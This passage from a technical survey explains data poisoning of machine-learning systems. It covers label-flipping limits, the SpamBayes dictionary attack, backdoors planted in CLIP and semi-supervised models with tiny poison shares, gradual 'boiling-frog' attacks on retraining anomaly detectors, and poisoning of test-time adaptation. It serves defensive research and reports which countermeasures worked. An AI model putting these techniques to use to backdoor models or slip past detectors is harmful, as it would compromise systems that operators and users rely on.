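To turn any of these results into a guarantee about a real system, an operator needs a limit on ε that comes from outside the data. Without knowing ε, the operator can compute a median but can't say how far off it might be, as Luo and Gao (2024) point out in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*. An operator who knows that there is no poison can halve the margin of error by collecting four times as much data. If the operator knows only that ε is at most 5 percent, Luo and Gao's formula implies that, ignoring constants, halving the margin given by a thousand points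 takes a trillion points, even if all the data happens to be clean.

Guessing ε is risky. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) say in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* that one earlier defense, which needed the expected share of outliers as an input, performed significantly worse when that figure was wrong, especially when there was no attack. It is better to impose a limit on ε than to guess its value. If a service has 10,000 equally active users and counts the same number of requests from each, an attacker with 100 of the accounts supplies 1 percent of the data, however many requests they send. The operator then has to stop the attacker from opening more accounts, which may be an easier problem.

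The clean data also has to be regular. Suppose the operator knows that the lengths of genuine requests have a standard deviation of at most 100 bytes, but not whether they follow a bell curve. If 95 percent of the requests received have one length and 5 percent are about 460 bytes longer, the longer ones could all be genuine or could all come from an attacker. The average length of genuine requests differs by 23 bytes between these two cases, compared with the 13 bytes for a bell curve. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) reports that the unavoidable error for such data is proportional to the square root of the poisoned share, so reducing that share by a factor of 100 reduces the error only by a factor of 10.

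The bounds on the mean are useful only if an attacker has to move the center a long way to do much damage. Attacks designed purely to do damage often fit this assumption. Paudice and colleagues found that such attacks on linear classifiers produced obvious outliers, which a filter could remove. Attacks that only changed the labels of existing examples did less damage to an unprotected classifier, but were much harder to detect and did more harm once the filter was in place.

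Some attacks barely need to move the average. If a detector accepts any request that closely resembles one it has stored as normal, the attacker needs only one stored request close to the target. Similarly, suppose a backdoor's trigger phrase appears in 100 of a million training examples, all written by the attacker. Poisoned examples are then only 0.01 percent of the data but 100 percent of the examples that contain the phrase. Ghitu and Wicker note that 0.01 percent has been enough to plant a backdoor in earlier research. A bound on the average barely constrains how the model will respond to the phrase, and a trusted sample of ordinary data would not contain it.

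## Would labels protect the learner?

Labels seem to be what an operator needs to tell whether cluster B is a new service or an attack. If someone reliable marked each request in B as legitimate or malicious, the two explanations would no longer fit the same data. But it doesn't follow that the missing labels cause the exposure to poisoning, or that labeling the data would end it.

A label gives the learner an answer to reproduce, and it may also bring in information from someone the attacker does not control. Labels from an analyst who reads old traffic and marks the intrusions do both. If senders instead marked their own requests "legitimate", the training data would be fully labeled, but the attacker would supply some of the labels. Barreno and colleagues assume that a defender can get true labels, for example by sorting examples by hand or observing their effects on a test system. They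 add that it is only sometimes safe to assume the attacker cannot choose the label, as when people carefully label the data by hand.

### A limit on labeled learners

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that has to find a rule dividing examples into two classes. It can ask for a labeled example of either class. With probability ε the reply comes from an adversary, who knows the true rule and everything the learner has computed so far, and who may return anything at all. The learner has to find a rule whose error rate in each class is below a target a, however the genuine examples are distributed. Kearns and Li proved that, for almost any set of possible rules, no learner can guarantee this unless

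ε < a / (1 + a)

Here β is the poison share and ε is the allowed error. A learner that must be right 90 percent of the time can therefore tolerate less than 9.1 percent poison. The condition rearranges to a > ε/(1 − ε), the same threshold that limited the unlabeled learner.

The proof works the same way, by making two different truths produce identical data. Suppose a learner knows that page views are legitimate and password-guessing attempts are malicious. It must learn whether file uploads are legitimate and calls to a programming interface (API calls) are malicious, or the reverse. Whichever kind is legitimate makes up 10 percent of legitimate requests, and the other makes up 10 percent of malicious ones.

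If uploads are legitimate and API calls are malicious, an attacker with one-eleventh of the data can add API calls labeled "legitimate" and uploads labeled "malicious". Genuine uploads make up 10 percent of the other ten-elevenths of the "legitimate" examples. They are therefore one-eleventh of all "legitimate" examples, the same share as the false API calls. The "malicious" examples are balanced in the same way. If API calls are legitimate instead, the attacker does the opposite and the learner receives the same data, so it can't tell the two cases apart. A learner that guesses wrong about either kind misjudges 10 percent of a class.

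More examples cannot break this tie. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* notes that the limit holds for any sample size, and proves that learning just below it also takes many examples. If the poison share is below the limit by Δ, the learner needs at least on the order of a/Δ² examples, so halving the gap quadruples this minimum. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes a stronger adversary, called "nasty noise", as at least as difficult for the learner as malicious noise.

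Random labeling mistakes are much less harmful than deliberate ones. Kearns and Li cite a result by Angluin and Laird that, for some useful sets of rules, a learner can tolerate any rate of random label errors below one half. If careless staff mislabel 40 percent of uploads, 60 percent still have the right label, and with enough examples it becomes clear which label is in the majority. An attacker does more damage with fewer false labels by putting them all on rare kinds of request, where a few are enough to create a tie.

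Kearns and Li found one advantage in having labels for both classes. Suppose a learner trains only on normal traffic, which includes 100 rare kinds of request that together make up 10 percent of it. An attacker adds one malicious kind at the same rate as each of the others, about 0.1 percent of the data. The learner now has 101 rare kinds in its data and cannot distinguish the malicious one. If it rejects them all, it blocks 10 percent of normal traffic, and if it accepts them all, it lets in the attack. A learner that also received labeled attacks would find the malicious kind among those attacks.

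In general, when the number of possible rules is finite, a learner with examples of both classes can tolerate a poison share of up to about a quarter of the allowed error, or 2.5 percent in this example. However, finding the right rule may take impractically long. An averaging detector trained only on supposedly normal traffic has the one-class learner's problem. Collecting labeled attacks would help it if most of the labels were correct.

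### Correctly labeled spam

A learner can be vulnerable even when its training data is correctly labeled. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrates this with an attack on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker sent messages that the victim would correctly label as spam. The attacker could write anything in the body of a message but could not choose its label or control its headers.

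SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in the two kinds of mail. If s is the share of spam messages containing the word and h is the share of legitimate messages containing it, the score is, before a small adjustment for rare words,

s / (s + h)

The filter then combines the scores of the most informative words and sorts the message into "legitimate", "unsure" or "spam". Suppose a word appears in 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 1 of 5,000 spam messages. Its score is about 0.05, which is good evidence that a message is legitimate. If an attacker sends 101 spam messages that all contain the word, its score rises to 0.83. The dictionary attack described earlier does this to almost every word at once.

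Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the email of the energy company Enron. One version of the attack used 98,568 words from an English dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most common words in a collection of Usenet posts, which included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, about 1 percent of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail, enough that most users would be better off without the filter.

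The 1 percent figure makes the attacker's contribution look smaller than it was, because each attack message was so long. When 204 attack messages made up 2 percent of the mail, they contained about 86 percent of the words, or about 6.4 times as many as all the original mail. Counting messages therefore understates how exposed a filter is if it learns from words.

A more focused attack needs fewer words. A contractor who wants to block a rival's bid can send spam containing the rival's name, products and employees. Nelson and colleagues tested this kind of attack on an inbox of 5,000 messages. When the attacker could guess half the words in the target message, 100 attack messages caused the filter to misclassify the target 32 percent of the time. With 300 attack messages, guessing 30 percent of the words changed the filter's classification of 60 percent of the 20 targets.

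The researchers also tried the quiz-set defense described earlier, using past mail with known labels. It caught every dictionary message without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. But it could not identify the focused attacks, because they damaged the filter's response to a message that had not yet arrived, and the labels covered only past mail.

The labels did restrict what the attacker could achieve. The attack barely changed how the filter treated spam, so it could block legitimate mail but not directly get an advertisement accepted. Nelson and colleagues note that an attacker who could also get messages labeled as legitimate might get advertisements accepted too. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov let their attacker control labels. Their attack copies a point from one class, gives it the other class's label and then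 moves it step by step in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error.

### A wrong label passed along a chain

Many systems use semi-supervised learning, which combines a small labeled set with a much larger unlabeled one. The model learns from the labeled examples, guesses labels for the others, and trains on its own guesses. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, tested whether an attacker could corrupt such a model without changing any labels.

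Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a particular photograph of a dog as a bird. Adding the photograph to the unlabeled data is not enough, because the model will probably recognize the dog. The attacker instead picks a correctly labeled bird picture from the training set and blends it with the dog picture in varying proportions:

blend = (1 − α) · bird + α · dog

where α runs from 0 to 1. All of these blends go into the unlabeled data. The model first learns that the original picture shows a bird. It then gives the same label to the blend that looks almost identical, trains on that label and becomes confident about the next blend. The label passes along the chain until it reaches the dog. In one training run, the model had learned the first picture after ten passes through the data and began to label the target as the attacker wanted at around the eightieth.

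Across three image collections and three training methods, the attack succeeded 67 percent of the time when the attacker supplied 0.1 percent of the unlabeled data, and 91 percent of the time at 0.5 percent. For CIFAR-10, 0.1 percent is about 50 images. These rates come from eight attempts in each setting. In a larger test with 1,600 models, less data and shorter training, the attack succeeded 51 percent of the time. An attacker who knew none of the labeled examples succeeded in about half of attempts when supplying 1 percent of the unlabeled data.

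More labels helped protect some methods but not others. On CIFAR-10, the attack against a method called MixMatch succeeded in five of eight attempts with 40 labeled images, but in only one of eight with 4,000. Against FixMatch, a more accurate method, the attack succeeded in seven of eight attempts with either number of labels. Carlini found that more accurate methods were generally easier to poison, possibly because they get more information from the unlabeled data.

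A person checking the images could reject obvious blends without labeling anything. Carlini therefore used an image-generating network to produce more natural pictures between the two endpoints, and nine out of ten attacks still succeeded with 1 percent poison. Software that monitored how the model's predictions changed during training was more effective, and one such defense completely separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

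### Captions as labels

Contrastive learning trains a model to place related items close together in an abstract space and unrelated items further apart. One widely used version, CLIP, learns from web images and their captions. To classify a new image, it compares the image with descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and chooses the closest. The captions serve much the same purpose as labels, although nobody labels the images for training.

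Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked CLIP by adding false image-caption pairs to its training data. To make the model classify a chosen photograph as a basketball, an attacker adds copies of it with captions about basketball. Three such pairs among three million gave the photograph the intended label, out of 1,000 possible labels, in 40 percent of trials. They also planted a backdoor by adding a small patch to various images and giving them captions from a chosen category. With 300 patched images, or 0.01 percent of the data, the backdoor worked about half the time.

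In one respect, captions are less convenient for an attacker than ordinary labels. A supervised classifier can fit a mislabeled image only by changing how it treats the image. CLIP can also fit a false image-caption pair by changing how it represents the caption, which would leave the image correctly classified. Carlini and Terzis got around this by using many different captions, since it is easier for the model to change its representation of one image than of a whole set of captions.

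They compare their poison shares with the roughly 1 percent that earlier attacks on supervised image classifiers required. However, those were "clean-label" attacks, in which every poisoned image needs a correct label so that a human reviewer won't notice it. Carlini's earlier paper points out that a large supervised model will also learn a wrong answer from a simple mislabeled example, but that such examples are easy to detect. Much of the difference between 1 percent and three pairs in three million may therefore come from the lack of human review of the caption data rather than from the training method. The experiments also used different models and datasets, so they do not directly measure the effect of human review.

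Backdoors do not require captions. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) considers an attacker who supplies at most 0.5 percent of a set of unlabeled images and does not know the model's design or training settings. The attacker needs a few reference pictures from the target category. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) concludes from earlier attacks of this kind that training on unlabeled data is "not inherently safe", and extends them to models that only sort images into groups. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) report that researchers have poisoned most kinds of unsupervised model in some way.

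### The same poison with and without labels

A more informative test is to give the same poisoned data to both kinds of learner. He, Zha and Katabi (2022) did this in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, using availability attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3 percent of its brightness range, too little for people to notice, but could not change the labels. One model learned from the images and labels together. The other learned to represent the images without labels, then used labels only to train a simple classifier on top. Without poison, the second model was 91.8 percent accurate, compared with 10 percent for random guessing among the ten categories.

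| Poison | Accuracy with supervised training | Accuracy with contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial poisoning, designed against supervised training | 8.7% | 81.5% |
| Unlearnable examples, designed against supervised training | 19.9% | 91.3% |
| Contrastive poisoning, designed against contrastive training | 10.0–10.2% | 60.7–68.0% |

The first two attacks add similar noise to every image in a class. A supervised model can then predict the label from the noise and learn almost nothing about the pictures, so it fails on clean images. Even very simple noise can work. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang et al., 2026) describes an earlier method that adds artificial random patterns that a straight boundary can separate by class. This shortcut is of little use to a contrastive model, which has no labels to predict at this stage, so here the labels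 made the learner more vulnerable even though they were all correct.

Contrastive training has a different weakness because it typically teaches a model to match two altered versions of the same image, made for example by cropping it or changing its colors. He and colleagues designed noise that survives these changes, so the model can match the versions by their noise instead of their content. The attack in the table also adds the same noise to every image in a category, which is why it works on the supervised model too. A version with different noise for each image reduced the contrastive model's accuracy to 44.9 percent.

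In all these tests, the attacker poisoned every image. This is realistic for a dataset owner who wants to stop others from training on it, but not for a stranger adding data to someone else's collection. When the attacker poisoned half the images, the contrastive model's accuracy was 83.7 to 86.4 percent, compared with 85.2 percent when it trained on only the clean half. At that share, poisoning the images did little more harm than removing them. The results show how each kind of training can fail, but they are weak evidence about attackers who control a small share of the data.

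Ignoring labels can also help when the attacker has falsified them. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger patch to pictures of dogs and labels them as birds. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) attributes the resulting backdoor mainly to the usual practice of training the whole model on labels at once. Its defense first learns to represent the images without labels, so it can still represent a patched dog much like other dogs. It then trains the final layer on the labels, identifies the examples whose labels seem least credible and retrains the model without using those labels. The researchers report that this reduced the threat from backdoors and kept accuracy high on ordinary images.

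By contrast, *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) provides evidence that labels can help. It compared supervised and contrastive training on CIFAR-10 images degraded by effects such as fog and frost. Supervised accuracy stayed fairly stable as the fog or frost became stronger. The accuracy of a contrastive model sometimes fell by half, from about 80 to 40 percent. Labels can teach a model to disregard fog, because foggy birds and clear birds have the same label. A contrastive model depends on its designers to choose image changes that teach it the same thing, and it did badly when their choices did not suit the damage. But nobody designed the fog to mislead either model, so the experiment tested poor-quality data rather than poisoning.

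### When the attacker cannot choose the label

The contamination model helps separate the value of labels from the value of their independence from the attacker. If the attacker writes the labels on the poisoned data, they can choose any distribution Q over pairs (x, y). The proof for unlabeled data still applies unchanged, and the limit is still ε/(1 − ε). The same is true of user ratings when an attacker can submit them. Labels can still help in other ways, for example by giving an anomaly detector examples of attacks, but they do not remove the basic ambiguity.

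If a reliable outsider labels everything, Q can contain any inputs but only with true labels. Kearns and Li's construction then fails, because it requires API calls with false labels. A learner that kept a separate record for each kind of request would soon find out which kinds were legitimate, even if the attacker sent most of the requests. This protection depends on the labeler's independence, because labels written by the attacker would not provide it.

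However, most practical learners generalize instead of keeping a separate record for every kind of input, so a correct label on one example can lead to errors on others. SpamBayes used the correct label of a whole message as evidence about each of its words. Clean-label attacks on image classifiers exploit a similar weakness, so independent labels make those attacks harder but don't rule them out.

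Independent labels are also expensive for the defender. Carlini and Terzis cite an estimate of several million dollars for labeling ImageNet, a standard image collection, and Carlini notes that human review of unlabeled data would defeat the purpose of using it. A defender who can afford only some review could use it on a small trusted set, or on the rare groups of examples where an attacker needs the fewest poisoned points. Either way, most of the protection comes from the reviewer's independence, and it covers only the question the reviewer answered. For example, a reviewer who correctly marks a message as spam has not checked whether the filter should learn from every word in it.

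## How much does retraining on live data give the attacker?

The limits worked out earlier cover a single round of training. A detector that follows drift retrains repeatedly, and the attacker starts each round from wherever the last one left the center. How far the attacker can move the center depends mainly on how much old data the detector keeps and how much of the new data comes from other people.

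### The best point to send

Consider the version of the averaging detector that trains only on points it has accepted. Poison outside the radius has no effect on it, so every useful poison point is the current center c plus a step of length r at most. Let a be an arrow of length one pointing from the center to the target. Only the part of the step that lies along a brings the center closer to the target. That part is largest when the whole step points along a and is as long as the rule allows:

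x = c + r·a

The attacker therefore sends a point on the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the target. In the running example, with an average of 500 bytes and a radius of 200, the first poison request should be 700 bytes long. With n = 1,000, that request raises the average by 0.2 bytes, so the next can be 700.2 bytes long. According to Kloft and Laskov, an attacker who always takes the best next step against this detector also gets the best result overall.

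### The price of discarding old data

Assume for now that the attacker sends all the new traffic. If the detector keeps its n initial points and every later one, the first poison point is one of n + 1 points and moves the center by r/(n + 1). The second moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i poison points, the displacement in radii is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Nelson and Joseph analyzed this case in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov later gave another proof. To reach a displacement D, the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, which grows exponentially with D.

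If the detector instead keeps a fixed window of n points and subtracts its current average each time a new point arrives, every poison point moves the center by r/n. The displacement is then simply

D = i/n

| Displacement wanted (radii) | Poison points needed if the detector keeps everything | Poison points needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 6,400 | 2,000 |
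| 3 | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

The table is for n = 1,000. If the detector keeps all its data, the attacker's earlier points stay in the average along with the original clean data, so each new point moves the center less. To move the center by one more radius, the attacker has to multiply the total amount of data by e, or about 2.7. A detector with a fixed window discards old points, so the thousandth poison point moves the center as far as the first.

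A detector that keeps all its data also adapts slowly to legitimate changes. Suppose it has kept 100,000 requests when a redesign of the website makes requests 100 bytes longer. The next 1,000 requests raise its average by only about 1 byte. A detector that holds just the latest 1,000 requests would have caught up, provided it accepted them all. Kloft and Laskov conclude that keeping everything largely defeats the purpose of a detector that learns as it runs, and they suggest a large fixed window as a compromise. With a window of 10,000, the attacker would have to send 30,000 points to reach a displacement of 3, but the detector would follow drift only a tenth as fast as with a window of 1,000.

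The choice of which point to discard gives the defender little protection. Removing a random stored point gives the attacker the same progress, on average, as subtracting the current mean. Removing the oldest point makes the attack easier, because the first points to leave are clean ones well behind the moving center, and losing them pushes the center further forward. With n = 1,000, a displacement of 3 then takes roughly 1,700 poison points instead of 3,000.

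Kloft and Laskov found that the center still moved at a steady rate when the detector removed the stored point most similar to each new one, a rule that looks safer because it should preserve the variety of the data. They tested it on artificial data with a window of 100 points and between 2 and 100 measurements per point. The center moved faster when there were more measurements, and with many measurements this detector was even less secure than one that subtracted its average.

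### When other people use the server too

Real servers also receive legitimate requests, which pull the center back. Suppose each arriving point is poison with probability ε and clean otherwise. A poison point at the edge moves the center forward by r/n. A clean point lies, on average, at the original center, so once the center has moved D radii, a clean point pulls it back by D·r/n on average. The forward and backward movements balance when ε = (1 − ε)D, which gives

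D = ε / (1 − ε)

Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected displacement approaches this value and never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts. The limit is 0.053 radii at a 5 percent poison share, 0.25 at 20 percent and 1 at 50 percent. In the running example, an attacker with 5 percent of the traffic can move the average by about 10.5 bytes, and needs half the traffic to move it the full 200. These are expected values, and a detector with a small window may drift past them by chance, but this random variation shrinks as the window grows.

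The formula also shows how much of the damage comes from retraining. If the detector retrained only once, with a share ε of the data placed at the edge of the original region, the center would move ε radii. The edge moves with the center, so in the next round the attacker can place poison slightly further out and gain another ε². Over many rounds, the total approaches ε + ε² + ε³ + … = ε/(1 − ε). Endless retraining raises the displacement from 0.05 to 0.053 radii at a 5 percent share, and doubles it from 0.5 to 1 radius at a 50 percent share.

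That is reassuring for small shares, but the proof assumes that the detector accepts every clean point throughout the attack. In practice, the detector starts rejecting short requests as the center moves, and those requests would have pulled the center back the most.

The attacker can move the average much further if the detector also rejects clean requests outside its radius. Suppose clean lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 bytes, as before. If the attacker sends 25 percent of the traffic, the formula gives a shift of 67 bytes, but with these rejections the balance point is about 125 bytes. Above a share of about 26 percent, there is no balance point, and the average keeps moving for as long as the attacker keeps sending. At 5 percent, the rejections only increase the shift from 10.5 bytes to about 14.

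The resulting false alarms give the operator something to watch. By the time the average has moved 125 bytes, about 23 percent of ordinary requests trigger an alarm, compared with 5 percent before the attack. Kloft and Laskov therefore analyze a detector that returns to a safe earlier state whenever its false alarm rate exceeds a cap α. They drop the assumption that it accepts every clean point, and show that the expected displacement is at most

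D ≤ (ε/(1 − ε) + α) / (1 − α)

With a poison share of 5 percent and a cap of 0.5 percent, this is 0.058, hardly more than the original 0.053. The proof requires clean data that is symmetric around the original center along the direction of the attack, and a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, and training on it only after estimating that rate.

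The cap has a drawback for honest users. After a real redesign, ordinary requests also raise alarms, so the detector may stop updating when updates are most needed. Kloft and Laskov warn that too low a cap would shut down retraining almost permanently.

### Attacks on a real web server

To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web traffic at a German research institute and collected 69 attack requests based on 20 known exploits. An exploit is an input that makes a vulnerable program run an attacker's code. They set the radius so that the detector would flag one normal request in a thousand, then measured how far each exploit lay outside it.

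All 20 exploits were close, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii beyond the edge. According to the formula, attackers would need between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of the traffic to get them accepted. Simulated attacks agreed well with these figures. The farthest exploit was accepted when the attacker had 16 percent of the traffic but not 14 percent, and the nearest was accepted at 6 percent but not 4.5 percent.

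In another test, the attacker sent all the new traffic. The detector stored 250 requests, and each new request replaced the stored one most similar to it. The attacker had to replace 2 to 35 percent of the stored requests, or roughly 5 to 88. The center moved about half as fast as the theory predicts for a detector that subtracts its average, partly because the ideal poison point does not always correspond to a byte sequence that anyone can send.

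The difference between exponential and linear effort is small at these distances. To move the center 0.179 radii with n = 1,000, an attacker who sends all the new traffic needs 179 points against a detector with a fixed window and about 196 against one that keeps all its data. Keeping all the old data protects against distant targets, but the exploits in this experiment were close.

Kloft and Laskov argue that buying 5 to 20 percent of the traffic on a busy site would probably be too expensive, but the expense depends on how long the window lasts. By their formula, an attacker with 16 percent of the traffic reaches the farthest exploit after the site has received about 3.3 windows' worth of requests. If the window holds 1,000 requests and the site receives a million a day, the attack takes about five minutes and some 530 poison requests. If the window holds a week of traffic, the attacker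 has to maintain that share for more than three weeks.

### Small steps against other detectors

An attacker can use the same approach against detectors that do not compute a simple average. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), which studied attackers sending chaff across the Abilene backbone network, also tested a slower attack in which the chaff increases a little each week. This "boiling-frog" attack helped later floods escape detection. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) used small steps against systems in which computers estimate network delays by exchanging positions on an imaginary map. The systems rejected implausible positions, but attackers who changed their false positions slowly enough could still push honest computers away from their correct positions.

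Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about industrial plants. Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The detector raised an alarm when the reconstruction differed from the actual sensor readings by more than a threshold. They tested it on data from a small water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research.

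The attacker in this study controls one sensor and wants, for example, to report a low water level so that the plant keeps filling a tank until it overflows. The detector receives the same false reading as the plant's controller. It retrains on recent data that has not raised an alarm, so the attacker can introduce false readings step by step. Kravchik and Shabtai assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, including its retraining schedule. They used two methods to choose the steps. The simpler one moves part of the way from the last accepted reading towards the target and takes a smaller step if that raises an alarm. The other works backwards through the training process to calculate which change to the poison would help the attacker most.

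Neither method could hide any of the ten recorded attacks at full size. After the researchers reduced the attacks, four got through, including one that needed no poison because it was already below the alarm threshold. Adding two related sensors to the detector stopped the other three, and lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped the one that needed no poison.

A plausible reason for this resistance is that the water level in a tank depends on the flow in and out, so an attacker who falsifies the level but not the flow produces combinations of readings that never occur in normal operation. To make the network accept them, the attacker has to change the relationship it has learned between level and flow without making it fail on genuine readings. The averaging detector doesn't learn such a relationship, so it lacks this protection.

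A year later, however, the same two researchers and a colleague got more alarming results from the same plant (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*). They tested seven of the attacks. When the detector examined two time steps at once, the simpler method succeeded in all seven cases, using 1 to 11 poisoned samples (stretches of false sensor data). When it examined 30 time steps, six attacks still succeeded, using 5 to 39 samples.

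For two attacks on the first tank, poisoning failed in the 2020 study but succeeded in the 2021 study with only one or two samples. Both studies used the same four sensors, two time steps and a threshold of 0.2, so extra sensors do not explain the difference.

The two studies used different false readings, though. The 2020 study used recorded attacks, most of which reported values far outside the normal range. One reached 1.814 on a scale where normal readings ran from 0 to 1. The 2021 study simulated attacks by altering normal data, and changed a reading by no more than the full width of the normal range. It also used a network whose final layer limited its output, and trained it to a lower error before the attack.

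No experiment changed these conditions one at a time, so we can't be certain which mattered. The size of the false readings seems the most likely explanation, because both studies also tested artificial waves and found that a false value was easier to hide within the wave's normal range than above its peak. In the 2020 study, neither method could hide any significant attack at the peak. In the 2021 study, the largest hidden change was 0.5 at the peak, the most that the network's final layer allowed, and 0.9 at the bottom of the wave, where the false value stayed within the normal range. If size is the explanation, the 2020 result shows that it is hard to make an extreme reading look normal through poisoning, but it is less reassuring about false readings that would be ordinary at another time of day.

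The later study also found that poisoning could be slow. On the artificial waves, many attacks needed several times as much poison as original training data. With unlimited time, the attacker could get any target accepted within the range the final layer allowed. But Kravchik and colleagues point out that during such a long attack, either natural changes in the plant would probably undo the poisoning or a human operator would notice it.

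Several defenses slowed the attack further. A lower alarm threshold forced the attacker to take smaller steps and blocked some attacks completely. By the paper's estimate, the threshold could fall to 0.05 without causing false alarms on this dataset. Examining more time steps at once also helped, and lowered the detector's overall score only from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831, where 1 is perfect. Another defense, tested on the artificial waves, ran two detectors side by side, one examining 2 time steps and the other 22. Hiding a change of 0.5 took 8 poisoned samples against the first alone and 5 against the second alone, but 62 against both together.

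### Models that adapt while in use

In test-time adaptation, a model retrains on the inputs it is about to classify. For example, an image classifier trained on clear photographs can adjust itself to each batch of unlabeled foggy pictures before classifying them. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) notes that the technique is lightweight enough to be attractive for personalizing models for individual users, but that learning online without labels gives attackers a new way to attack.

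Many image networks rescale their internal signals using an average and a measure of spread, and a model that adapts to each batch usually recalculates both from that batch. It may also change some of its weights to make its predictions on the batch more confident. The batch is in effect a very short retraining window, so an attacker whose pictures share a batch with other people's can change the answers those people get without waiting for a later round of training.

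In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) attacked models that adapt to live data, using ImageNet-C, a large collection of photographs with artificial fog, blur and other damage. An attacker who controlled 5 percent of a batch could make the model give a chosen wrong label to a chosen picture in over 92 percent of attempts, without altering that picture. The attacker knew the model's current weights and could see everyone else's pictures in the batch, which Wu and colleagues say might require a malicious insider.

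*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that such assumptions exaggerate the danger. In its version, the attacker knows the original model, which is often public, but not its weights after adaptation. The attacker also cannot see other users' inputs and has to attack while ordinary users are sending pictures. The paper also criticizes another early attack for inserting all its poison before adaptation began. That objection does not apply to all the earlier evidence, since *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) also scattered poison at random through the stream and found that a low share still did significant damage.

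Under the stricter rules, Su and colleagues tested two attacks of their own and a modified version of Wu and colleagues' attack. The table shows error rates on other users' pictures from CIFAR-10-C, a damaged version of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Without adaptation, the model's error rate was 43.8 percent.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Attack by Wu and colleagues, modified | Stronger of the two new attacks |
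|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, which makes predictions more confident | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% |
| EATA, which also skips uncertain pictures | 18.0% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA, which averages its weights over time | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.1% |
| ROID, which also averages its weights over time | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% |

The early attack lost most of its effect, as Su and colleagues had argued. But their own attack, under the same rules, left TENT with a far higher error rate than it would have had without adapting. The new attacks make the poisoned pictures resemble ordinary ones in the network's internal signals, so the damage carries over to pictures the attacker cannot see. The attacker keeps up with the changing model by training a copy on the model's answers to the attacker's own pictures.

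The methods that averaged their weights resisted poisoning best. In Su and colleagues' tests of defenses, the averaged model kept 99.9 percent of its previous weights at each update, which limits the influence of any one batch, much as a long window does for the averaging detector. They started with simple confidence-based adaptation, which had an error rate of 73.9 percent, and added defenses one at a time. Skipping uncertain pictures reduced the error rate to 35.9 percent, randomly altering the pictures reduced it to 20.1 percent, and averaging the weights reduced it to 19.8 percent, about the same as with no attack.

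Those error rates measure general damage, and an attacker with a narrower goal can do better. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studies an attacker who has no access to the original training data but can still create something like a backdoor, which affects only pictures with a trigger. The attacker knows the initial model but not the adaptation method, and cannot see other users' inputs. They prepare the poison by simulating many batches from their own pictures.

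In most settings, the model gave the attacker's label to between 80 and 97 percent of the pictures with the trigger. The overall mix of labels stayed close to normal, so an operator who only watched for a sudden excess of one label would probably miss the attack. Skipping uncertain pictures did not help, because the model was more confident about the poisoned pictures than about ordinary ones. Replacing the batch average with a median had limited the attacker well in the one-dimensional example, but here the attack still succeeded about 80 percent of the time.

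Averaging the weights over time was again the most effective defense and reduced the attack's success rate to about 13 percent. When Nguyen and Nguyen then blurred, cropped and flipped the poisoned pictures, the rate rose to about 41 percent. They attribute the increase to poison that pushes the model in a consistent direction. A long average cancels out erratic changes but lets consistent ones accumulate, including legitimate drift.

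## Can legitimate drift be told apart from contamination?

An operator who wants a model to adapt to legitimate changes but not to an attacker's has to tell the two apart. The usual tool for noticing change is a drift detector, which signals when recent data differs from older data. ADWIN, a popular one, keeps an older and a newer window of examples and signals when their averages are too far apart. Others need labels because they track a classifier's error rate and treat a rise as a sign of drift. None of them uses information about who caused the change. If the average request grows from 500 to 530 bytes, the signal is the same whether the website has a new page or an attacker has been sending long requests.

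Responding to detected drift can make poisoning worse. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes a common two-stage response. At a warning signal, the system starts storing recent examples and trains a replacement model on them. At a drift signal, it switches to the replacement. An attacker who triggers both signals therefore causes the system to adopt a model trained on a batch that contains the poisoned examples.

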